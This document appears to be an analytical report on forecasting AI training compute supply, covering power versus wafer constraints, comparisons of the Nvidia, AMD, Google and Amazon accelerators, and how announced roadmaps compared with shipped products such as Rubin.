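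If power instead grows by 58% a year, compute can grow only 2.0- to 2.2-fold a year. After five years, the world would have between a third and just over half of the compute it would have under the 2.5-fold trend. Power is therefore likely to limit supply before 2030 unless construction speeds up beyond that estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI also expected power to limit supply before chip production did. The main evidence against this is the rapid growth of individual sites. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at one data center had doubled every ten months, though this record is weak evidence of how fast total capacity is growing.

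### When power is the limit

If power is scarce, the value of a new generation is its gain per watt. Switching from GB200 to Rubin at Max-Q then adds almost nothing to peak BF16 throughput and multiplies peak FP8 throughput by about 2.2. If compute-die wafers are scarce instead, the same switch multiplies BF16 throughput by 1.6 and FP8 throughput by 3.5. In actual FP8 training, Rubin's advantage per package is about 2.2 instead of 3.5, so the gain per watt may be only 1.3 to 1.5. It could be somewhat higher if chips waiting for data draw much less than their rated power.

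Operators can also run more chips at lower clocks. Going from Max-P to Max-Q lets a site install 20% more Rubins. If each keeps 90% of its throughput, the site's total rises 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). The gain should be larger in training, where much of the time goes to memory and network transfers, which do not depend on the clock speed of the Tensor Cores. If matrix multiplications take half of each step, slowing them by 10% leaves each chip at about 95% of its speed, and the site gains 14%.

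The operator pays for 20% more GPUs to get 8 to 14% more computation, which makes sense only if chips are easier to obtain than power. When wafers are scarce, every GPU should run at Max-P, because a lower setting would waste 5 to 10% of the supply. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs at reduced power, partly because they don't have enough electricity.

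Scarce power also changes how long old chips stay in service. The electricity used by one H100 could instead run about half a Rubin, providing roughly four times the FP8 throughput. A forecast should therefore assume that operators retire working Hopper GPUs earlier if power limits supply than if wafers do.

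## Converting AMD, Google and Amazon roadmaps to the same units

Nvidia uses about 60% of TSMC's packaging capacity, and most of the rest goes to accelerators designed by AMD, Google and Amazon. A forecast that treats all of this capacity as producing Nvidia GPUs will be wrong to the extent that the other designs get more or less throughput from the same silicon, packaging and memory.

The table puts their recent parts beside Blackwell and Rubin. "Missing" marks a gap that a forecaster has to fill with an estimate.

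| | B300 | Rubin | AMD MI355X | AMD MI455X | Google Ironwood | Google TPU 8t | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense PFLOP/s | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | Missing | 0.67 |
| FP8, dense PFLOP/s | 5 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 20.1 | 4.6 | Missing | 2.5 |
| FP4, dense PFLOP/s | 15 | 35 | 10.1 | 40.3 | None | 12.6 | 2.5 |
| Compute dies | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | Missing | 2 |
| Compute silicon | 1,600 mm² | 1,600 mm² | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
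| Process | 5 nm | 3 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm | Missing | 2 nm, unconfirmed | 3 nm |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB | 192 GB | 216 GB | 144 GB |
| HBM bandwidth, TB/s | 8 | 19.2 | 8 | 23.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Rated power | 1,400 W | 1,800–2,300 W | 1,400 W | Over 2,000 W, estimated | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Fast-link domain | 72 | 72 | 8 | 72 | 9,216 | 9,600 | 144 |

Halving a sparse figure to get the dense rate works for the H100 but not for every chip. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 671 trillion operations per second for Trainium3 in BF16 and 2,517 trillion with sparsity, a ratio of 3.75, so halving the sparse figure would give almost twice the true dense rate. AMD's chips do have a two-to-one ratio in BF16, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) confirms that the MI455X's 40 PFLOP/s in FP4 is dense. Google's "SparseCore" is a separate unit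 for looking up entries in large tables and is unrelated to sparse throughput.

Older parts matter for the installed base. The last column converts them to H100-equivalents in BF16.

| Part | BF16, dense PFLOP/s | FP8, dense PFLOP/s | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth, TB/s | Fast-link domain | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 1.31 | 2.61 | 192 GB | 5.3 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.46 | None | 95 GB | 2.8 | 8,960 | 0.46 |
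| Google Trillium | 0.92 | None | 32 GB | 1.6 | 256 | 0.93 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 96 GB | 2.9 | 64 | 0.67 |

Every conversion needs a stated number format because the result depends on it. Trainium3 equals 0.68 H100s in BF16 but 1.27 in FP8. Amazon says it connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips for the AI company Anthropic in its Project Rainier cluster, which comes to about 340,000 H100-equivalents in BF16.

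### AMD's stacked chiplets

Dividing throughput by the number of compute dies works for Nvidia but not for AMD. The MI455X would have 0.63 PFLOP/s per die in BF16, a third of Rubin's figure, because AMD uses eight small dies where Nvidia uses two large ones.

XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* describes the layout. TSMC makes the eight compute dies on its 2-nanometre process and bonds four to each of two larger base dies, which are made on the 3-nanometre process that Rubin reportedly uses. Each base die contains 96 MB of cache and the connections to six HBM stacks. Two more dies handle links to other chips. A count of scarce silicon therefore has to include both the compute dies and the base dies, which come from different production lines.

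Each compute die has 32 working processor blocks and two spares. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* reports 65,536 FP4 operations per block per clock cycle, and AMD lists a peak clock of 2.4 GHz. Multiplying 256 × 65,536 × 2.4 × 10⁹ gives 40.3 PFLOP/s, so the listed peak assumes that all 256 working blocks run at the maximum clock speed.

Small dies waste less silicon. At the defect rate assumed earlier, 82% of 200-square-millimetre dies have no defect, compared with 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies. But packages with many dies, like AMD's, are more likely to fail in assembly. If 1% of mounted dies fail, about 11% of packages with 12 dies fail, compared with 2% of packages with two.

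AMD's comparison with Nvidia is fair on arithmetic throughput but out of date on bandwidth. AMD (2026) puts its Helios rack, which holds 72 MI455Xs, 15% ahead of Vera Rubin in both FP4 and FP8. That is consistent with Rubin's dense rates of 35 PFLOP/s in FP4 and 17.5 PFLOP/s in FP8. XPU.pub and Jon Peddie Research instead compare AMD's dense 40 PFLOP/s with Rubin's sparse 50, which makes the MI455X look slower than Rubin when it is faster. AMD's slides also show a 6% lead in memory bandwidth and a tie in link bandwidth, but they use Nvidia's earlier figures for Rubin. With Nvidia's current figures, AMD leads by about 20% in both.

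From the MI355X to the MI455X, FP8 and FP4 throughput rose fourfold and BF16 throughput doubled, so AMD made much the same choice as Nvidia with Rubin. Earlier AMD headline figures need converting from sparse to dense rates. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350 GPU* reports 20 PFLOP/s in FP4 for the MI350 series, which is the sparse rate and equals 10 PFLOP/s dense.

AMD has not disclosed the MI455X's power. ServeTheHome puts the Helios rack at more than 245 kW, or at least 3.4 kW per GPU, compared with 3.15 kW for Rubin at full power. On those figures, AMD's lead in compute per watt is at most 17% in BF16 and 7% in FP8.

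The next family, the MI500, can't go into the table yet because AMD has promised a more than 2,000-fold gain in inference throughput over four years, which doesn't give a usable FLOP/s figure. TechRadar's *AMD says its Instinct MI500 AI Accelerator will come in 2027* (2026) lists a 2-nanometre process and HBM4E memory, and ServeTheHome expects the chips near the end of 2027, with a mix of copper and optical links. AMD has announced little about the MI600 beyond its 2028 release date.

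### Google's systolic arrays and torus

A TPU multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of simple circuits that each multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total and pass values to their neighbours. A 256 × 256 array performs 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle but needs only 256 new input values, because each value is reused as it crosses the grid. This saves wiring and energy, but a matrix only 128 columns wide leaves half the array idle, so a model with many narrow experts can fall well short of peak throughput.

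The network differs even more from Nvidia's. In a three-dimensional torus, each chip connects directly to six neighbours, and the links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side. This layout suits adding up gradients, because partial sums can travel around rings of neighbouring chips. It suits expert traffic less, because a token may have to pass through many chips to reach its expert. If Google arranged 9,600 chips as 20 × 20 × 24, the farthest pair would be 32 steps apart, whereas a single switch connects any two GPUs in an NVL72 rack. A 9,600-chip TPU domain is therefore not equivalent to an NVLink domain 133 times the size of an NVL72.

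Google's inference chip, TPU 8i, has moved away from the torus. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), its network needs at most seven steps where a torus would need 16. The training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the torus. Optical switches let Google choose the shape of each group of chips. They also let it replace a failed chip with a spare and resume training from a checkpoint, which should reduce lost time.

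Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* says that single Nvidia GPUs are faster but that Google has an advantage at the level of the pod, Google's name for one torus of chips. A pod has a peak of 121,000 PFLOP/s in FP4 because it has 9,600 chips. Forty-eight Vera Rubin racks, with 3,456 GPUs in total, have the same peak. Pod totals reflect how many chips Google can connect, so a supply forecast should not use them.

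Google's generational gain also mixes formats. StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* reports that a TPU 8t pod has nearly three times the computing power of an Ironwood pod. That compares TPU 8t's FP4 rate with the Ironwood pod's 42,500 PFLOP/s in FP8, Ironwood's fastest format. If TPU 8t runs FP8 at half its FP4 rate, as most recent chips do, each chip performs 6.3 PFLOP/s in FP8, 1.4 times Ironwood's 4.6.

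On the same reasoning, BF16 would run at a quarter of the FP4 rate, or about 3.2 PFLOP/s. Both figures are guesses, and the BF16 figure is less certain because Nvidia, AMD and Amazon have all recently let BF16 throughput lag behind lower-precision throughput. The manufacturing process is also uncertain. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) says only that TSMC apparently makes the compute dies on its 2-nanometre process.

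### Amazon's smaller chips

Amazon builds less throughput into each chip and connects more chips together. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) advertises 4.4 times the compute of the previous system. The increase comes from using 144 chips instead of 64, a factor of 2.25, and from raising each chip's FP8 throughput by a factor of 1.94. In BF16, a Trainium3 is less than 1% faster than a Trainium2.

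Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* reports that the 144-chip system matches Nvidia's GB300 rack only in FP8.

| Format | 144 Trainium3s, PFLOP/s | 72 B300s, PFLOP/s | Trainium3 ÷ B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 97 | 180 | 0.54 |
| FP8 | 362 | 360 | 1.0 |
| FP4 | 362 | 1,080 | 0.34 |

Trainium3 accepts 4-bit numbers (FP4), which save memory, but processes them no faster than 8-bit ones. A forecast that assumes a general move to NVFP4 training therefore shouldn't apply the throughput gain to Amazon's chips.

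In December 2025, Amazon promised that Trainium4 would have at least six times Trainium3's FP4 throughput and three times its FP8 throughput. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a year later AWS chief executive Matt Garman raised the FP4 figure to ten times, with five times the memory bandwidth, twice the memory and twice the power efficiency. He expects the first systems to be in production in the second half of 2027.

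| Trainium4, converted | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 25 PFLOP/s | 10 × 2.5, December 2026 |
| FP8 | At least 7.6 PFLOP/s | 3 × 2.5, December 2025 |
| BF16 | Missing | |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 2 × 144 |
| HBM bandwidth | 24.5 TB/s | 5 × 4.9 |

Most of Trainium4's tenfold gain in FP4 throughput over Trainium3 probably comes from a bigger chip and faster 4-bit circuits. If the doubled power efficiency refers to FP4 throughput, each Trainium4 will draw five times as much power as a Trainium3. FP4 throughput per gigabyte of memory rises fivefold. Trainium4 would have only about 70% of Rubin's FP4 throughput, assuming Amazon's figure is dense.

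Amazon's other new system, Trainium3SR, doesn't belong in a training forecast because it is designed for inference. It pairs Trainium3 with a memory chip that helps models generate answers faster (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

### Evidence on training utilization

Published evidence is much thinner than for Nvidia. On a slide, AMD reports measuring 20 PFLOP/s in FP4 on the MI455X, which is half of its peak and 3.3 times the MI355X's result. That implies about 6 PFLOP/s for the older chip, or 60% of its peak. These figures are for raw compute rather than a training run, so real training would achieve less. AMD also reports that a software release made training 2.4 times as fast on average across three mixture-of-experts models, which suggests the earlier software left more than half of the achievable speed unused.

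The best older result is from Google, which in 2022 reported an MFU of 46% for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. That is slightly higher than the 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. But both are dense models trained in BF16, so their results are weak evidence for the MFU of a mixture-of-experts model trained in FP8 on a torus network.

The evidence on Trainium is mostly about scale and inference. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 beats GB300 on inference performance per dollar, which depends on price as much as on utilization. The most useful training figure from Amazon's December event is about Nvidia's systems. Garman said Vera Rubin systems have nearly twice the training performance of GB300, which is close to the factor of 1.94 from MLPerf.

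The roofline calculation gives some idea of what to expect. The table shows how many operations per byte each chip needs to reach its peak throughput.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 210 | 910 | 1,820 |
| MI355X | 310 | 630 | 1,260 |
| MI455X | 220 | 860 | 1,730 |
| TPU 8t | Missing | Missing | 1,930 |
| Trainium3 | 140 | 510 | 510 |

Trainium3's circuits are the easiest to keep busy, so its utilization could well exceed Rubin's. The MI455X is close to Rubin in every format. Its memory bandwidth grew 2.9-fold, while its compute in FP8 and FP4 grew fourfold. ServeTheHome praises it as a rare chip whose bandwidth grew faster than its compute, which is true only in BF16.

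Until someone publishes better measurements, Rubin's central value of 25% of the mixed FP8 peak is a fair default for the MI455X, with a wider range on the low side because AMD's software has a shorter track record on systems of this size. For TPUs and Trainium, Blackwell's 30% is a reasonable guess.

### Does a wafer yield more compute as another design?

A 3-nanometre wafer with 40 usable large dies makes 20 Rubins, which together perform 80 PFLOP/s in BF16, 350 in FP8 and 700 in FP4. The examples below allocate the same wafer to AMD, Google or Amazon instead. The table doesn't include die areas for these three companies, so each example needs an assumption.

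The reticle limit keeps the MI455X's base dies from being much larger than Rubin's compute dies. If they are the same size and yield equally well, the wafer provides base dies for 20 MI455Xs, which together perform 101 PFLOP/s in BF16, 26% more than the Rubin chips the same wafer could provide.

AMD also needs 160 compute dies from 2-nanometre wafers. If four sit on top of each base die, each can measure at most about 200 square millimetres. Roughly 300 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so if 90% are usable, 160 take 0.6 of a wafer. AMD then gets 101 PFLOP/s from 1.6 wafers, or about 64 PFLOP/s per wafer, 20% less than Nvidia. So AMD's chips add to the supply of compute when only 3-nanometre wafers are scarce, but may reduce it when both kinds are. Both were short in September 2026, as Chen reported.

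Trainium3 can be compared more directly with Rubin because both use compute dies from the 3-nanometre family. If each of Trainium3's two compute dies measures 400 square millimetres, about 143 fit on a wafer. If 76% of those survive testing and packaging, the wafer yields 54 chips with a combined 137 PFLOP/s in FP8, 61% less than the Rubin chips from one wafer. If Rubin runs at 25% utilization, Trainium3 would need 64% utilization to match it.

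The assumed die size could be wrong, but Amazon probably still gets less compute per wafer than Rubin. To match Rubin, Amazon would need about 280 good dies per wafer, so each die could be no larger than about 180 square millimetres. Each would have to hold four processor cores, 128 MiB of on-chip memory and connections to two HBM stacks.

TPU 8t performs 12.6 PFLOP/s in FP4. If its compute silicon is one 800-square-millimetre die, a wafer with 40 good dies provides 504 PFLOP/s, 28% less than a Rubin wafer. If each package has two such dies, the wafer provides 252 PFLOP/s, 64% less than Rubin. TPU 8t apparently uses 2-nanometre wafers, which cost more. In BF16, a one-die TPU could provide about 60% more per wafer than Rubin if the guessed 3.2 PFLOP/s is right.

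Memory allows a firmer comparison, since all the makers publish how much HBM they use.

| Format | Rubin replaced by | Change per compute wafer | Change per gigabyte of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | MI455X | +26%, or −20% counting 2-nanometre wafers | −16% |
| FP8 | Trainium3 | −61%, if dies are 400 mm² | −71% |
| FP4 | TPU 8t | −28% with one large die, −64% with two | −52% |

Moving memory away from Rubin lowers peak supply in all three cases. HBM3E, which TPU 8t and Trainium3 use, may be easier to make than Rubin's HBM4, so the real loss could be smaller in the last two rows.

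A year ago, before Rubin, shifting memory from Nvidia to Google would have raised FP8 supply by more than a third. Nvidia's B300 and Amazon's Trainium3 both provide about 17 trillion FP8 operations per second for each gigabyte of memory, and Google's Ironwood provides 24 trillion.

### A mixed fleet against an Nvidia-only forecast

Production volumes have to come from outside estimates, but an example shows the size of the effect. Suppose Nvidia gets 60% of the HBM, Google 20%, and AMD and Amazon 10% each, in both the earlier and the current generation. The throughput columns give trillions of FP8 operations per second per gigabyte, and Google's current value uses the guess of 6.3 PFLOP/s.

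| Designer | Share of HBM | Earlier part | Throughput | Current part | Throughput | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 60% | B300 | 17.4 | Rubin | 60.8 | 3.5 |
| Google | 20% | Ironwood | 24.0 | TPU 8t | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| AMD | 10% | MI355X | 17.5 | MI455X | 46.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon | 10% | Trainium2 | 13.5 | Trainium3 | 17.5 | 1.3 |
| Fleet | 100% | | 18.3 | | 48.7 | 2.7 |

A forecast based only on Nvidia chips would predict a 3.5-fold gain from the new generation, while this fleet's gain is 2.7-fold. It would also overstate current throughput by 25%. The error is smaller in BF16, where the fleet's gain is 1.4-fold instead of 1.6-fold and its throughput is 7% below Rubin's.

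Differences in utilization narrow the gap. Rubin's gain in actual FP8 training is only about 2.2. If the other designs achieve their full peak gains, the fleet's gain falls to 1.9.

The result depends heavily on Nvidia's share of the memory. If AMD, Google and Amazon keep the same proportions relative to one another, peak FP8 throughput per gigabyte is 10% below Rubin's when Nvidia has 80% of the memory, 20% below at 60%, and 30% below at 40%.

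That share could move toward designs with less throughput per gigabyte, because customers compare chips by price rather than by wafer use. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027, and argue that Nvidia's large markups leave room to undercut it. However, Amazon will also install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, which would push the share the other way. If all were Rubins, matching their combined peak BF16 throughput would take about 12 million Trainium3s. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* put Amazon's total Trainium deployment at just over 1 million chips in December 2025.

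## How past roadmaps compared with what shipped

Trainium4, Rubin Ultra and Feynman have been announced but have not shipped, and Rubin's specifications changed nine months after Nvidia announced that the chip was in full production. A forecast for 2030 relies on such announcements, so it needs an estimate of how late new chips tend to be and how far they differ from their announced specifications.

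In the tables below, "confirmed" means the company itself gave the date or figure, "reported" means journalists or analysts gave it, and "reported and denied" means the company disputed their account.

### From "in production" to volume

When chip companies say a chip is "in production", they may mean that TSMC has started making wafers, that a few customers are testing early samples, or that server makers are delivering racks by the thousand. Only the last stage adds much to the supply of compute, and Rubin took most of 2026 to reach it.

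| Date | Rubin milestone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Nvidia puts Rubin on its roadmap for 2026 | Confirmed |
| 2025 | Nvidia promises volume production in the second half of 2026 | Confirmed |
| January 2026 | Nvidia announces "full production" | Confirmed |
| Early 2026 | First samples go to customers | Confirmed |
| May 2026 | Nvidia announces a ramp into full production | Confirmed |
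| June–July 2026 | First systems go to cloud companies | Reported |
| August 2026 | Volume shipments begin | Reported |
| August–October 2026 | Sales reach $20 billion in one quarter | Confirmed |
| December 2026 | Shipments exceed 1,000 racks a month | Confirmed |

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the January announcement at the CES trade show. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* said the platform would arrive in the second half of the year. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* reported that the chips had come back from the factory and Nvidia was still getting the first systems to work in its labs, a much earlier stage than "full production" suggests.

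On 31 May, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production", which GamesBeat covered in *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. In August, NVIDIA described the platform as "now in full production".

Accounts of the first shipments also disagree. Mujtaba (2026), in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72*, reported deliveries in mid-June. Wccftech, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, expected them to start in July, with mass shipments from the third quarter. Peterson (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin Architecture*, dated volume shipments from August. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), published on 29 October, reported that Nvidia had confirmed racks had been going to customers since the previous week.

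Nvidia booked $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue in the quarter that ended in October, so the first sales came before late October. This is likely because Nvidia sells much of its hardware to server makers, who then build the racks, so it can record a sale weeks before a finished rack reaches a data center.

Nvidia's announcements of "full production" have been a poor guide to when a chip generation will ship. Nvidia said the H100 was in full production in September 2022, about a month before server makers began delivering systems. It said the same of Blackwell in May 2024, roughly six months before large-scale sales began. For Rubin, the gap was at least seven months. Quarterly sales and unit counts are better evidence of when a generation starts to add significantly to the supply of compute.

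### Nvidia's dates

| Product | Announced | Promised | First shipments | Volume | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | March 2022 | Third quarter of 2022 | Autumn 2022 | November 2022–January 2023 | Little or none | Confirmed |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Ramp in the third quarter of 2024 | Late 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | About three months | Reported, then confirmed |
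| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | March 2025 | Second half of 2025 | July 2025 | August–October 2025 | None | Confirmed |
| Rubin | June 2024 | Second half of 2026 | June–July 2026 | August–October 2026 | None | Confirmed, except first shipments |
| Kyber rack | March 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Not yet | 2028 | More than 12 months | Reported and denied |

Blackwell is the clearest example of a delay. In May 2024, Huang told investors that shipments would begin in the second quarter and ramp up in the third. In early August, the technology news site The Information reported a design flaw that would delay the chip by three months or more. Later that month, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed Blackwell's mask, the pattern printed on the wafer, to get more working chips. It moved the ramp to the quarter running from November through January. Huang later said that the chip had worked but its yield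 was low, and that the fault was Nvidia's.

The delay reduced the supply of compute less than it might have because Nvidia kept selling Hopper. TSMC makes both generations on versions of its 5-nanometre process, so it could use wafer capacity meant for one to make the other. A Blackwell die is also only 1.25 times as fast as an H100 die in BF16 and FP8.

Blackwell's late start didn't delay its successors. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each arrived in the half-year Nvidia had promised for it in March 2025. Rubin also arrived in the year Nvidia had given in June 2024, before Blackwell's flaw became public. A delay to one generation therefore doesn't necessarily push back every later one.

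Older roadmaps were less accurate. Nvidia's October 2023 schedule listed the generation after Blackwell, under the placeholder name X100, for 2025. Nvidia instead released Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of the existing design, that year, and the new architecture came in 2026, a year later than scheduled. Feynman's 2028 release date could be similarly unreliable, because Nvidia set it three years ahead, in 2025.

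Reports in 2025 that Rubin was delayed also proved wrong. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI GPUs not delayed*, they claimed that Nvidia had postponed the chip to redesign it for 2,000 W instead of 1,800 W, so that it could compete better with AMD. Nvidia called the reports of a delay incorrect and said Rubin was on track, but did not rule out changes to the chip. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab* repeated the target of the second half of 2026, which Nvidia met. The reports were closer on power, since Rubin's top setting is now 2,300 W.

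### How many Rubins arrived

Nvidia met its date for Rubin, but the number of chips it shipped is harder to establish. In August, the company forecast $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales for the quarter, or 20% of its data center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Shilov confirmed the $20 billion, and Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, so the actual share was about 19%.

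Nvidia calls the Vera Rubin NVL72 ramp its fastest ever, and TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* lists racks in operation at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. The ramp is the fastest in dollars, but Blackwell replaced its predecessor faster as a share of sales. Blackwell's first large quarter brought in $11 billion, about 31% of Nvidia's data center revenue at the time. Share matters more for forecasting average chip speed, because it shows how much of the new supply still comes from the older generation.

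*엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) gives the best unit figure for Vera Rubin. At Nvidia's conference in Washington on 1 December, vice president Ian Buck said that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month, or 72,000 GPUs, and that customers received systems a month after the first production rack was built. If Nvidia had shipped 1,000 racks every month from August to December, the total for 2026 would be 360,000 GPUs.

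The investment bank Nomura has a much higher estimate of 1.63 million Rubin-family units in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Those units would fill about 22,600 racks, almost two years of shipments at 1,000 a month. Nvidia may ship well over 1,000 racks a month, and some Rubins go into eight-GPU servers instead. Nomura may also count a chip when TSMC finishes packaging it, months before anyone switches it on. A forecast of factory output can use a figure like Nomura's, but a forecast of compute in service should start closer to Nvidia's.

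Nomura cut its estimate by 19%, from about 2 million units, when it moved some deliveries into 2027 because of production constraints. Forecasts from 2025 were higher still. TweakTown's article on the rumoured redesign gave an expected 5.7 million Rubins for 2026. Nvidia was counting dies at the time, so that figure might mean 2.85 million two-die packages. Nomura's current estimate is 43% below the smaller figure.

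A product can therefore arrive on schedule but in far smaller volume than forecast. The 5.7 million figure was an outside estimate that Nvidia never promised to meet, but many supply forecasts start from such estimates. Nvidia's total sales have kept growing. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reports that interim chief executive Colette Kress expects revenue to rise another 12% next quarter. Blackwell presumably accounts for much of that revenue.

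### Announced and delivered specifications

The next table compares announced figures with those for the finished product. All compute figures are dense unless marked otherwise.

| Specification | Announced | Delivered | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 1.0 PFLOP/s | 0.99 PFLOP/s | −1% | Confirmed |
| H100, memory bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | +12% | Confirmed |
| Blackwell in GB200, memory | 192 GB | 186 GB | −3% | Confirmed |
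| GB300 rack, FP4 | 1.1 EFLOP/s | 1.08 EFLOP/s | −2% | Confirmed |
| Rubin rack, FP8 | 1.2 EFLOP/s | 1.26 EFLOP/s | +5% | Confirmed |
| Rubin rack, FP4, reported as dense in 2025 | 3.6 EFLOP/s | 2.52 EFLOP/s | −30% | Confirmed |
| Rubin rack, FP4, sparse | 3.6 EFLOP/s | 3.6 EFLOP/s | 0% | Confirmed |
| Rubin, memory bandwidth, from the 2025 figure | 13 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | +48% | Confirmed |
| Rubin, memory bandwidth, from the January 2026 figure | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% | Confirmed |
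| Rubin, NVLink bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | −17% | Confirmed |

Apart from differences of 1 or 2%, which are probably rounding, the only compute figure that fell short was Rubin's FP4 rate. Nvidia announced 3.6 EFLOP/s for the rack in March 2025. Its final specification sheet still lists that number, but as a sparse rate for inference. The dense rate for training is 2.52 EFLOP/s. In FP8, the finished rack is slightly faster than Nvidia first announced.

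Nvidia announced memory bandwidth of 13 TB/s for Rubin in 2025, raised the figure to 22 TB/s by January 2026, and cut it to 19.2 TB/s in October. A forecast based on the 2025 figure would have been too low, and one based on the January figure too high.

In *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, Amir (2026) writes that Nvidia "quietly" edited the sheet. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) gives the old and new values for both kinds of system.

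| Specification | NVL72 rack, before | NVL72 rack, after | Eight-GPU server, before | Eight-GPU server, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,580 | 1,400 | 176 | 130 |
| Memory capacity, TB | 20.7 | 20.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| NVLink bandwidth, TB/s | 260 | 216 | 28.8 | 24 |
| Network bandwidth, TB/s | 28.8 | 32.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The cut in memory bandwidth comes from running each connection more slowly. A Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks, and each stack has 2,048 data connections. ServerNews reports that their speed fell from 10.75 to 9.375 billion bits per second. At eight bits per byte, the new speed gives

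**8 × 2,048 × 9.375 / 8 = 19,200 GB/s**

or 19.2 TB/s. The old speed gives 22 TB/s.

The eight-GPU server lost more bandwidth than the rack. Its 130 TB/s comes to about 16 TB/s per GPU, 26% below the original figure, so the rack's per-GPU bandwidth doesn't apply to every Rubin sold. The server may also have lost a little compute. TecStudio lists cuts from 280 to 270 PFLOP/s in NVFP4 training and from 140 to 130 PFLOP/s in FP8. The old values are exactly eight times Rubin's per-GPU rates, so they almost certainly describe this server. ServerNews reports no change in AI compute, which is correct for the rack and the single GPU.

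According to TecStudio, Nvidia said that the figures published during development were preliminary targets for the architecture, and that the final figures are what the system can sustain in qualified volume production. Nvidia added that outside benchmarks had already used the production specifications, so those results need no revision. For the same reason, a forecast based on measured Rubin throughput needs no further deduction for the slower memory and links.

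This explanation covers what changed but not why the hardware missed its targets. Months earlier, Wccftech had reported rumours that Nvidia was struggling to run HBM4 at full speed because some memory makers' base dies, the bottom layers of the stacks, were of poor quality. Micron had announced stacks that could deliver 2.8 TB/s each, enough for 22 TB/s across eight, but the final specification needs only 2.4 TB/s per stack. The rumours are consistent with the lower memory bandwidth but don't explain the NVLink cut.

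Wccftech's later article on the July shipments suggested that the rumours of specification changes were wrong because Nvidia had finalized the production design. Williams also notes in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp* that sampling typically means a company has frozen its main performance and power targets. Nvidia still lowered two published bandwidth figures after the samples shipped. Forecasters should treat memory and link speeds as provisional until Nvidia publishes a specification sheet for the shipping product.

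### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

The plan for the 2027 generation has changed more than the plan for any earlier generation. VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin* summarizes the original version: four large compute dies per package, 1 TB of HBM4E memory, about 100 PFLOP/s in NVFP4 and a new rack, all due in the second half of 2027.

| Rubin Ultra | Original plan | Reports in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
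| Compute dies per package | 4 | 2 | Reported |
| FP4 per package, probably sparse | 100 PFLOP/s | About 50, at Rubin's speed | Calculated |
| Memory per package | 1 TB | As little as 192 GB | Reported, in testing |
| Memory per compute die | 250 GB | As little as 96 GB | Calculated |
| Kyber rack | Second half of 2027 | 2028 | Reported and denied |
| Largest copper NVLink domain in 2027 | 144 packages | 72 packages | Reported |

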